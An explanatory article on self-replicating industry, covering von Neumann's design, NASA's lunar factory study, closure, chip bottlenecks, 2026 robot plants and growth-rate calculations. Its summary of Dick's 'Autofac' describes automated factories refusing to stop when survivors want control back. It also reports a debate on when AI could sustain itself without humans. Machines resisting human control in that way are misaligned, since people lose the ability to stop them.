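# Self-replicating industry and how fast it could recover compared with human populations

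## What a self-replicating industry is

A self-replicating industry is a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that together can produce more of every kind of thing they consist of, without human workers. Nobody has built one. Mathematicians and engineers have worked on the idea since the 1940s, and it has drawn new attention because AI systems may at some point be able to run the machinery that people run now. The idea is of interest mainly because machines that build machines could in principle multiply far faster than people do, which would matter for economic growth, military power and recovery from a catastrophe that destroys most of a civilisation. Almost every growth figure in this literature is calculated from data on today's industry, and many of the calculations appear in essays and research notes that have not been peer reviewed.

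### The network that copies itself

A self-replicating industry is a network of mines, factories and machines that together could build a copy of the whole network. No single machine in it needs to be able to copy itself. A robot arm, for example, contains steel, bearings, magnets, copper wire and computer chips, but it can't refine copper or etch a chip by itself. In the network, the mine supplies the smelter, the smelter supplies the wire mill, and the wire goes into motors for the robots and excavators that open the next mine and build the next smelter. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey of the field, makes the same point about a single factory, which would be self-replicating if it could make and assemble all of its own parts, "even if none of the individual machines within that factory" could replicate.

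A single lathe can make only a few of the parts in a lathe, but a machine shop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts of every tool it contains. A machinist still has to guide the cuts and assemble the parts, and outside suppliers provide the steel and electricity. A system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply from within. The machine shop has high closure in parts and very little in anything else.

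Freitas and Merkle describe a commercial design that went somewhat further. A company called Science Network sold small production plants in 12-metre shipping containers, for jobs such as smelting grey iron, forging ball bearings or making storage batteries. It had also designed an assembly plant that could make more than 700 kinds of these containers, up to 1,872 containers a year. Freitas and Merkle found nothing published on whether the assembly plant could use the containers it made to produce a second assembly plant, but they thought it plausible. Even if it could, every container would need human operators, so the system could grow no faster than its owners could find staff.

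A self-replicating industry would also make things other than itself. Taylor and Dorin, who wrote a history of self-replicating machines, distinguish replicators that only copy themselves from "manufacturing self-replicators", which also make other goods, and have a further class for replicators that can evolve (cited in Gershenson and Čejková, 2021, *Artificial life*). A self-replicating industry would be a manufacturing self-replicator. Its owners could use the same steel and robot labour to build more steelworks or to build houses or tanks, and whatever they used for houses or tanks would slow the copying.

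### Growth rate and doubling time

A stock that makes more of itself grows exponentially, meaning that the amount it adds in a year is proportional to the amount already there. If K(0) is the stock at the start, the stock after t years is

K(t) = K(0) × e^(gt)

where g is the growth rate, the continuous yearly rate at which the stock grows. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or 0.693/g. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the stock doubles every 1.2 years. After one full year it is about 80 per cent larger, and not 59 per cent, because machines finished in January are already building other machines in February.

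Suppose an ordinary factory makes 10,000 robots a year but never builds another factory. A self-replicating industry starts with 10,000 robots, along with the mines and plants to match, and doubles every 1.2 years. In the first 1.2 years, the factory makes more new robots, 12,000 compared with 10,000. After twelve years, the factory has made 120,000 robots, while the self-replicating industry has doubled ten times, to about 10 million. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If it were two years, the industry would double only six times in the same period and have 640,000 robots. This is why much of the argument about self-replicating industry is about whether the doubling time is one year, two, or ten.

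Ordinary industry also reinvests part of its output, but its physical output doubles only every few decades. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, attributes this slower growth to the limited supply of workers. A country can use the output of its steelworks and machine shops to build a second car plant, but it cannot manufacture the people to staff it. Once everyone who wants a job has one, further factories would stand idle, so nobody builds them. According to Binder, this is why economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the remaining fifth to replace worn-out equipment.

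The constraint would disappear under full automation, when machines could do every physical and mental task of production that people do now. Industry could then build its own workers from metal, motors and chips. Using US government data on what each industry buys from the others, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The calculation assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to that. He argues that such an AI could also do physical work through robots. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it across a whole economy.

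Binder's explanation of why people consume so much is also incomplete. A shortage of workers makes extra factories useless, but people also consume because that is what they want an economy for. The human owners of an automated economy might keep spending much of its output on themselves. The yearly doubling is therefore best read as the fastest growth that Binder's assumed production methods allow if all output is reinvested.

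### Von Neumann, Dick and Drexler

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler proposed that machines already reproduced, though only because people made them do it. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work out in detail what a machine would need to reproduce without people. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It followed instructions on a memory tape to pick out parts and assemble them into a second machine like itself.

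A self-replicating machine needs a complete description of what it is to build. If the copy must include that description too, the description seems to need a description of itself inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by storing the description on a tape and using the tape in two ways. A universal constructor reads the tape as instructions and builds a new machine without a tape. A separate device then copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the duplicate in the new machine. Von Neumann devised this scheme before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA, and living cells turned out to work in a similar way. They translate their DNA into working parts by one process and copy it by another.

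Von Neumann found the sea of parts hard to treat with mathematical precision, so he moved the design into a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell takes one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours' states. Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The first full computer implementation, by Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento, came in 1995 and used 32 states. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its instruction tape 145,315, about 23 times as many.

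Von Neumann's design shows that machine self-replication is logically possible. It doesn't show an engineer how to obtain the parts, because both the sea and the grid versions assume a ready supply of them. Konrad Zuse, who built an early programmable computer in 1941, approached self-replication as a practical manufacturing problem. In recollections that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he described a tool factory that could reproduce its own essential components, and complained that the idea had met with "complete opposition".

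Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955, is an early fictional version of the collapse scenario. During a world war, people set up a network of hardened automatic factories to decide what goods the population needs and deliver them. Five years later the survivors want control back, but the factories will not stop, and they are using up the raw materials the survivors would need to start again. The survivors set neighbouring factories against one another over scarce resources, which starts a war between the machines. In the ruins of one factory they then discover a hidden level that is still working and shooting out metal seeds, each of which can make a miniature factory. In engineering, too, a seed is the smallest set of machines from which a self-replicating industry can grow. Later writers seriously discuss the situation Dick described, in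 which industry comes through a war in better shape than the people who built it and competes with them for the same ore.

The engineering proposals came later, including a 1980 NASA study that designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. In his book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler coined the term "clanking replicator" for replicating systems built from large, ordinary machinery, to distinguish them from the molecule-sized assemblers that were his main subject. The term is informal and never became widely used. A self-replicating industry is a clanking replicator spread over many sites.

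### Robots making robots in 2026

Robots have helped to make robots for more than forty years. In January 1981 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc opened a plant near Lake Yamanaka. According to Freitas and Merkle, industrial robots there made other industrial robots, and nobody was present for one or two shifts out of three. The company had planned for 100 supervisors. The plant failed economically and closed. In April 1998 Fanuc tried again with a factory in which a two-armed robot with a three-dimensional camera and force sensors assembled smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle call the robots there effectively self-replicating, "given parts". Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed outside fiction. That is too strong a claim about assembly, which Fanuc's robots had been doing for years, but it is true of the whole job, because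 Fanuc's robots were supplied with parts, and producing those parts is nearly everything a self-replicating industry would have to do.

The most prominent new plant of 2026 is in Liuzhou in southern China, where the robot maker UBTECH began production on 12 September. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one ordinary shift per working day for a year. UBTECH advertises the plant with the slogan "robots build robots". Its Cruzr robots unload and stack pallets, load materials and carry them around the plant, according to the company's description as relayed by 曹 in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026). Other equipment handles final assembly: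 robot arms designed to work near people, power-assisted manipulators and rotating workbenches. Human operators work there too, according to Exame's *China abre 1ª fábrica do mundo que produz um robô humanoide* (2026). UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own, and Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) says the plant has yet to prove its planned capacity in sustained operation.

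In *BotQ*, its 2025 announcement of its humanoid factory, the American company Figure promised that humanoids would help build humanoids that same year, assembling key components and moving goods between stations under human oversight. But its 2026 production report did not mention any humanoids working on the line. Figure reported making one robot an hour, on a line with more than 150 workstations and parts from hundreds of outside suppliers. Just over 80 per cent of the robots passed their final check at the first attempt, and the rest needed fixing.

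A third line, in Foshan, opened in March 2026 under the label "fully automated". Xpert.Digital, an industry blog and a weak source, reports that engineers adjust the workstations by hand, and that people wire the sensitive electronics and clamp finished robots into the test rigs. The wiring claim is plausible, because in 2004 Freitas and Merkle listed routing wire harnesses among the assembly jobs that were still largely manual.

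In all these plants, robots work on the last stage of production, and people still do part of that stage. The steel, magnets, batteries and chips come from supply chains that employ far more people than the assembly halls do. UBTECH and Siemens built the Liuzhou plant, and neither company has reported that the plant's robots helped. An industry that could do all of this without people so far exists only in calculations. Two questions about it recur in the literature. The first is how fast such an industry could grow once it existed. The second is whether, after a collapse (a sudden loss of most people, most working industry or both), it would return to its earlier size before the human population did.

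## Which parts a factory must make to copy itself

Any estimate of how fast a self-replicating industry would grow assumes that the industry can make all of its own parts. The fullest study of that assumption is still Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980. One chapter describes a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, and later designers adopted its vocabulary of "closure", which refers to a system's ability to make all of its own parts.

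### Kinds of closure

Closure, measured by mass, is the fraction of the inputs needed to build a copy that a system makes for itself. A 100-tonne factory that makes 96 tonnes of its copy and imports the other 4 has 96 per cent closure. A factory with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it makes all the parts and directs the work itself.

To copy itself, a factory must be able to make each kind of part it needs, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A factory with 500 electric motors, for example, lacks what Freitas and Gilbreath call qualitative closure if it cannot wind a motor. If it can wind motors but has copper for only 300, it lacks quantitative closure. If it has enough copper but winds only one motor a day, the motors for the copy will take 500 days, and a factory meant to copy itself in a year lacks throughput closure.

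An engineer can fill a gap by adding a machine, but the new machine has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines. Whether the list ever ends depends on how many new kinds of part the making of each part adds on average. Call that number r. A design that starts with N kinds of part ends up with

N × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

kinds, which equals N/(1 − r) if r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the list doubles, and with r at 0.9 it grows tenfold. With r at 1 or more it never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath took the existing economy as evidence that the list does end, because the world's machines, with people operating them, already make all the world's machines. This is convincing, but it only proves that a set as large as world industry is large enough. They left open how small a complete set could be.

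For raw materials, the NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element the amount is

R = O/(E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a product that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a product with just 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kg. A factory can extract several elements from the same soil, and the hardest one to get therefore sets the total.

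The team compared a lunar factory designed around 18 elements with one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Full closure took 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product for the 18-element factory and 2,984 kg for the other. Both could reach 90 per cent closure with 14 kg or less. Because the last tenth required most of the soil, the team thought importing it might be cheaper. Copper is far more concentrated in the ores mined on Earth than in lunar soil, so a factory here would need to process much less material, but full closure would still be easier with a design that needs fewer and more common elements.

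A factory also needs energy closure, meaning that it can build its own power supply as well as its workshops. In one of the two NASA designs, each factory makes enough solar panels to run its copies, on top of its other products. Information closure means that the factory can direct all its own work, including repairs. The team estimated that a complete description of its other design would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, more than a third of it for a map of the landing site. A cheap memory stick now holds more than that, so storage is no obstacle. But someone would first have to write down everything the factory needs to know, and much of what keeps today's plants running is known only to the people who work there.

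### What a gap of four per cent costs

Suppose a 100-tonne seed makes 96 per cent of the mass of every new machine. To grow a thousandfold, it has to add 99,900 tonnes of machinery, and almost 4,000 tonnes of that, about forty times the mass of the seed, has to come from outside. At 90 per cent closure, the imports would come to almost 10,000 tonnes.

Imports also have to grow as fast as the factory. The last doubling, from 50,000 to 100,000 tonnes, takes 2,000 tonnes of imports, about as much as all the earlier doublings together. If the supplier can send only 20 tonnes a year, the factory can add only 500 tonnes of machinery a year, however much steel it can make. Its growth is then no longer exponential, and a factory of 50,000 tonnes would grow by 1 per cent a year.

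If imports stop, the industry can grow only until its stock of imported parts runs out. It then shrinks as its machines wear out. If 5 per cent of a 100,000-tonne industry wore out each year, it would need 200 tonnes of imports a year to stay the same size. Doubling the stockpile lets the industry double in size only one more time before the parts run out. This dependence on imports matters a good deal after a collapse, when the outside supplier may be gone.

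The 96 per cent figure comes from early studies of manufacturing in space, which found closures of 90 to 96 per cent. As Freitas and Gilbreath note, those studies looked at particular production jobs that did not involve replication, so the figure does not measure the closure of any self-replicating system. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts". These were mostly light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Measuring closure by mass understates the importance of these parts, since a robot without its control chips is almost complete by weight but cannot do anything.

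### Designs for factories in space

Engineers designed the best-known self-replicating factories for the Moon, where every imported kilogram has to come by rocket, so high closure is worth a lot of effort. In the more detailed of the two NASA designs, a 100-tonne seed lands and spends its first year unpacking. Five paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor, and other robots dig soil and haul it to a chemical plant that separates out the useful elements. Other sections of the factory cast, cut and assemble parts. A roof of solar cells covers the whole site, which starts as a disc 120 metres across.

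The team chose a mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and described the one-year replication time as a "strawman", or trial value. It then estimated the size of each section in a factory that could make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. The sections totalled 63 to 146 tonnes and needed 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. A factory in that range would make its own mass in about 8 to 17 months, so the assumed year is at least consistent with the design. The team called its numbers crude estimates.

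The estimates are weakest for electronics. The team's table gives 3 tonnes in brackets for making electronics, but the lower total of 63 tonnes adds up only without them. The main text describes how to cast and machine metal and basalt parts, and refers readers to a separate paper for the electronics.

The chapter also shows how much the growth rate depends on when new machines start work. If each factory builds one complete copy a year, there are 512 factories after ten working years, compared with 12,367 if every new machine helps with the building as soon as it is ready. Putting new machines to work immediately raises g in the growth formula from 0.69 to 1 per year.

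Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting industry on the Moon with machines that are too few and too light to copy themselves. These machines use poor materials to build a second generation that is cruder but produces more, and each later generation makes a wider range of things. People on Earth operate the robots remotely at first and hand over control as the robots improve. In the basic version, 12 tonnes of landed equipment grow into an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots in about 20 years. In a faster version, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots.

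The faster version grows nearly a thousandfold, and the landed equipment is only about 0.1 per cent of the final mass. At a constant closure of 96 per cent, it would need about 1,600 tonnes of imports. The plan therefore works only if closure rises close to 100 per cent along the way, which the proposed sequence of electronics is meant to achieve. The first generation imports complete machines. The second imports boxes of electronics, and the third makes its own circuit boards but imports the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and the fifth makes chips. Metzger and colleagues give a good reason for this order, which is that even tiny chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades of exponential growth. But they assume the hardest step, expecting that after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots on the Moon will build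 lithography machines as easily as people build them on Earth. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology.

A third proposal, in Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), keeps people in the system. Shubov thinks a fully autonomous factory may need technology that is centuries away. His guided factory makes almost all the parts it needs for growth from local materials, but imports the most complicated machinery from Earth. Astronauts operate it, though people on Earth might operate one on the Moon remotely. Shubov defines its doubling time as the time in which its mass, energy production and machine production all double. He observes that most industrial machines turn out their own weight in product within a few days. A whole factory doubles far more slowly, because one machine's product is usually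 only material for another.

The guided design avoids information closure, but its staff has to grow with the factory. If a hundred people ran the seed, a thousandfold expansion at the same productivity would need 100,000 people. The supply of workers would limit its growth, as Binder argues it does in today's economy. Shubov thinks that designing the system that shapes and assembles the parts could by itself take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

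### Why chips are the hardest part

A modern chip plant is at the end of a long supply chain. Suppliers must mine quartz, refine it into extremely pure silicon, and provide the gases, light-sensitive coatings and patterned masks. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, describes such plants as containing hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, which perform thousands of steps on each silicon wafer. In the cleanest rooms, a cubic foot of air may hold at most ten dust particles of half a micron or larger. A plant for the most advanced chips costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build.

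Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, more than the entire NASA seed. It also depends on lenses, mirrors, lasers and control computers from other firms, and those computers themselves contain chips. To make such chips without outside supplies, a self-replicating industry would have to build the printing machine, the machines that make its optics, and so on back to the equipment that mines the raw materials.

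Even with all the equipment in place, a new chip production process has a low yield (the share of chips that work) at first. A small change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and the engineer argues that nobody can simulate these interactions well enough to avoid trial runs. One wafer can take months to pass through the plant. For the most advanced processes, finding and removing the main causes of defects has historically taken one to two years.

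Chips get harder to make with each generation. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) describes Rock's law, an old industry rule that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. But a self-replicating industry could settle on an older kind of chip and keep copying the same plant.

Older chips would do for much of the machinery. Motor controllers, sensors and power converters don't need the smallest transistors, and chipmakers can print larger ones without extreme ultraviolet light. Older chips are less suited to running the AI that replaces human workers, because they do fewer calculations for the same electricity and area of silicon. The industry would therefore need more chips and more power stations. How serious an obstacle this is depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker, which nobody knows with any precision. Older chips still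 look like the better choice for a seed because they would make closure easier, although growth would be slower.

### Would chip production limit the speed of growth?

Binder estimated that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, but one of his readers disagreed with him about chips. The reader thought that doubling the most advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck, since it would require a huge expansion of a very complex sector with long lead times. More spending might not speed that up. The limit might appear only after the fourth doubling. Still, the reader thought chips were unlikely to prevent fast industrial growth altogether.

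Binder replied that chip production makes up too small a share of the necessary capital to matter much, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose a chip plant has a construction lag (the time between committing materials to a new factory and its first output) of three years, and the whole industry grows at 0.59 per year. For every plant in operation there must then be

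e^(0.59 × 3) − 1 ≈ 4.9

plants under construction. With a lag of one year, the figure would be 0.8. Having five plants under construction for every working one is affordable if chip plants are a small part of the economy, but somebody has to make the equipment for them. The suppliers of lenses and lasers would have to expand at the same pace, well ahead of the chip plants. Binder acknowledged that he had not investigated chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his data. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as estimates for the human brain suggest, and accepts that growth could be much slower if it needed a thousand times more.

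The Samsung engineer is far more pessimistic. The engineer's essay estimates how much faster chip production would grow if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14 per cent a year. The engineer expects 16.8 to 18.2 per cent over the next two to three years with the AI, even if capable humanoid robots were also available, which would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four.

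The engineer gives good evidence about delays but weaker evidence about growth. It takes months to assemble a lithography machine and about a month for concrete to reach full strength, and no amount of intelligence would shorten either by much. But neither delay limits how many machines or buildings a larger workforce could put up at the same time. The limit in the essay comes mainly from ASML and its suppliers, whose capacity is fixed in the short run. This is a strong reason to expect slow growth in the first few years, but a weaker reason to expect it once the industry has had ten years to build more suppliers. The engineer calls the 20 to 30 per cent speed-up "ultimately a guess". Binder calculates a steady rate for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Chips could well hold back growth in the early years and matter less later, but neither side has done the detailed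 study of chip suppliers that could settle this.

### When machines could manage without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra calls such systems "self-sufficient AI". They would have to run and repair their mines, power plants, chip plants and robots, and be able to expand them. In practice this is full closure, with AI supplying all the information. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

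Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, probably because of repairs and thin profit margins. Humanoid robots have further to go, because their hands cannot match human touch and precision, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week costs too much to keep. He expects it to take another ten to twenty years after a good prototype exists to reach 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots.

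Cotra thinks that poor control limits today's robots more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing designs much more useful, and companies already build thousands of these robots a year. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if good robots existed and production doubled every year. He accepted that manufacturing growth would be fairly predictable, but said that repair costs would not be.

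Such a trend would not be enough to fulfil Cotra's forecast if Lee is right about the numbers. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, ten annual doublings would bring production to about 10 million a year, with about 20 million built in total, well short of 100 million. But Cotra imagines an AI civilisation that needs millions of robot bodies, which the same trend would supply in time. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on how small a complete industry can be, the question the NASA team left open in 1980. Cotra also sees a route without a large robot workforce, in which very capable AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

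They also disagree about how many people an almost complete system would still need. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough, working alongside millions of robots and following an AI's directions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would need far more, because if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its jobs, that person has to be in Chile, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

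Lee's best argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error, though it would do the work badly at first.

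Her second answer is stronger. Lee doubts that replacing the people in a chip plant would raise its output much, and the Samsung engineer's account supports him, since advanced plants already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair. Companies may have little reason to automate the last few repair jobs when a technician can do them, but full closure requires automating every one. The same is true of jobs at the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays and computer code from the same broad training. Without them, it is hard to see who would pay to automate all these jobs one at a time.

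Lee and Cotra each named things to watch over the next two or three years. Lee would look at how many humanoid robots companies make, and above all at what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people still do the last 1 per cent of each job. UBTECH's new plant in Liuzhou provides some evidence about the number of robots, but little about how long they last. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, and whether general-purpose robots get better at coping with small surprises. She would also like someone to count the people still needed across the whole chain behind AI, from power plants to chip plants. She has no such count, but she and Lee agree that the number today is probably in the tens of millions.

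## The growth rate of an economy whose workers are machines

The growth rate of a complete self-replicating industry would depend mainly on how much new equipment its existing equipment can make in a year. Statistical agencies already collect most of the relevant numbers for today's industry. If researchers assume that robots and AI could take over every job, they can use those numbers to estimate a growth rate without designing the machines.

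### How long a factory or a robot takes to pay for itself

The quickest estimates to make require little more than prices. Davidson and Hadshar made two in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, and warned at the start that the work is rough. Both assume today's physical technology and AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

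Forethought estimates industry's doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, and their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) was about $2.6 trillion. (Forethought's note prints "bn" for both figures, which must be a slip.) At that rate, manufacturers need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to make goods worth as much as their buildings and equipment. Forethought treats this as a doubling time of about two years, but that would be right only if factories stored everything they made for two years and then put it all to work at once. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.48, or 1.4 years.

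Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens it a little. The estimate also leaves out the cost of labour, but robots would be cheaper than people and could work through the night, and they expect the extra hours to outweigh the cost. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less. The management factor is the largest of these adjustments and has the least evidence, since the motor and cutting edge of a machine tool limit how fast it cuts steel, however well it is managed.

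The other estimate comes from comparing a humanoid robot's earnings with its price. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year, because it could work three times as many hours and do twice as much per hour. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They don't think robots could double in five months. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner recovers that cost over many years. If recovery now takes ten years and the number of robots doubled every year, the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of the year or two it takes now. Both problems are less serious at a doubling time of about two years. Cheaper design and management work then lowers their estimate to about one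 year.

Davidson and Hadshar rightly give the robot estimate less weight. The $240,000 figure depends on what employers now pay for human labour, which is scarce. Binder finds that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it cost only $30,000. But he still expects a whole automated economy to take about a year to double, because extra robots are of little use without more steelworks and power stations.

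The factory estimate's $5.4 trillion also leaves out the capital of the companies that supply manufacturers with ore, electricity and transport. If those suppliers need more capital per dollar of value added than manufacturers do, the whole system will grow more slowly than the factories alone would. Electricity supply, at least, needs a lot of capital.

Forethought's note is also inconsistent about the doubling time, which is on the order of a year in its main text and "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, but their makers could draw materials and workers from the rest of the economy. A self-replicating industry would have to expand all its suppliers at the same pace.

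### Including every supplier

Binder includes suppliers, and their own suppliers, by using input-output tables, the government data on what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the mix of inputs each industry uses stays fairly stable for five years, at least while the structure of the economy stays roughly the same.

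John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine on a grid, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy with fixed recipes can expand. If people consume nothing and every sector grows at the same rate, the condition is

x = Ax + (gB + D)x

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a list of the yearly output of each sector.
- A is a table of materials and services. Its entry for steel and cars, for example, is the amount of steel that carmakers use up for each unit of cars.
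- B is a table of capital. Its entry for machine tools and cars is the stock of machine tools that carmakers must have for each unit of cars they make per year.
- D is a table of wear. Its entries give the amount of each capital good that a sector must replace each year per unit of output.
- g is the growth rate.

The left side is everything the economy makes. On the right, Ax is what the sectors use up in production and Dx replaces worn-out capital. The total stock of capital is Bx, so growth at rate g takes gBx of new capital goods a year.

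When g is low, some output is left over. Raising g increases the need for new capital goods, which shrinks the surplus. At one rate, with one particular mix of sectors, no good has any surplus, and at any higher rate at least one good runs short whatever the mix. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of non-negative numbers, guarantees exactly one such rate if every sector depends directly or indirectly on all the others and the economy can at least replace what it uses up. This rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

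An economy with only two sectors is enough to show how the calculation works. Each unit of materials uses up 0.1 units of materials and requires 1.0 unit of machines as capital. Each unit of machines uses up 0.4 units of materials and requires 0.8 units of machines. Let m be the yearly output of materials and n the yearly output of machines. The two sectors use up all the materials, so

m = 0.1m + 0.4n

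which gives m = 0.444n. The stock of machines is 1.0m + 0.8n, and all new machines go to enlarge it:

n = g(1.0m + 0.8n) = g × 1.244n

The growth rate is therefore 1/1.244, or 0.80 per year, and the economy doubles in about ten months. For every 100 machines it makes in a year, it has 124.4 at work and produces 44.4 units of materials. The machine builders use 40 of those units, and the other 4.4 go back into making materials.

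If 10 per cent of the machines wear out each year, 12.4 of the 100 new machines only replace old ones. The growth rate falls to 0.70, and the doubling time rises to almost exactly a year.

The economy grows at this rate only with the right mix of sectors. If half of the 124.4 machines were in each sector, the machine builders could make only 78 machines a year. Ignoring wear, the stock would at first grow at 0.63 per year, and 40 per cent of the materials would pile up unused. Any real economy would start with the wrong mix, and correcting it would take time.

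A machine that runs twice as long each week does the work of two, which halves the capital requirements to 0.5 and 0.4. In the example without wear, this doubles the growth rate to 1.6 per year. Most factories today stand idle at night, so a good part of the fast growth in Binder's results comes from running existing kinds of machinery for longer.

### Binder's results for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first of a series of forum posts, Binder solves the same equation for 398 sectors of the US economy. He takes the recipes from the government's tables for 2017 and the capital from official estimates of equipment and structures each industry owns. He adds about $7 trillion of public roads, waterworks and power systems, since industry could not run without them, which brings the total to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value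 a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 per cent.

Binder calculates the growth rate for four levels of plant use. For manufacturing, he uses a Census Bureau survey of how much plants produce and how much they could. In the table below, each column adds one more cost to those on its left, and all figures are annual growth rates.

| How plants run | Free labour | Adding robots and computing | Adding costlier mining and energy | Adding construction lags |
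|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Binder expects an autonomous economy's growth rate to fall between those in the two bottom rows. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people do, but equipment would still need to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out. The lower rate is the safer guide because the last row assumes that plants never stop. The last row's rate also depends more on Binder's assumption that machines wear out with age, however hard they work. If they wore out in proportion to their use, the growth rate would be about 9 percentage points lower in the last row and 2.5 points lower in the round-the-clock row.

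With free labour and plants running round the clock, the economy grows at 0.85 per year and doubles in about ten months. The costs of robots and computing lower the rate to 0.79. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel to account for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, which lowers the rate further to 0.70. Construction lags reduce it to 0.59, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. All these rates assume full reinvestment.

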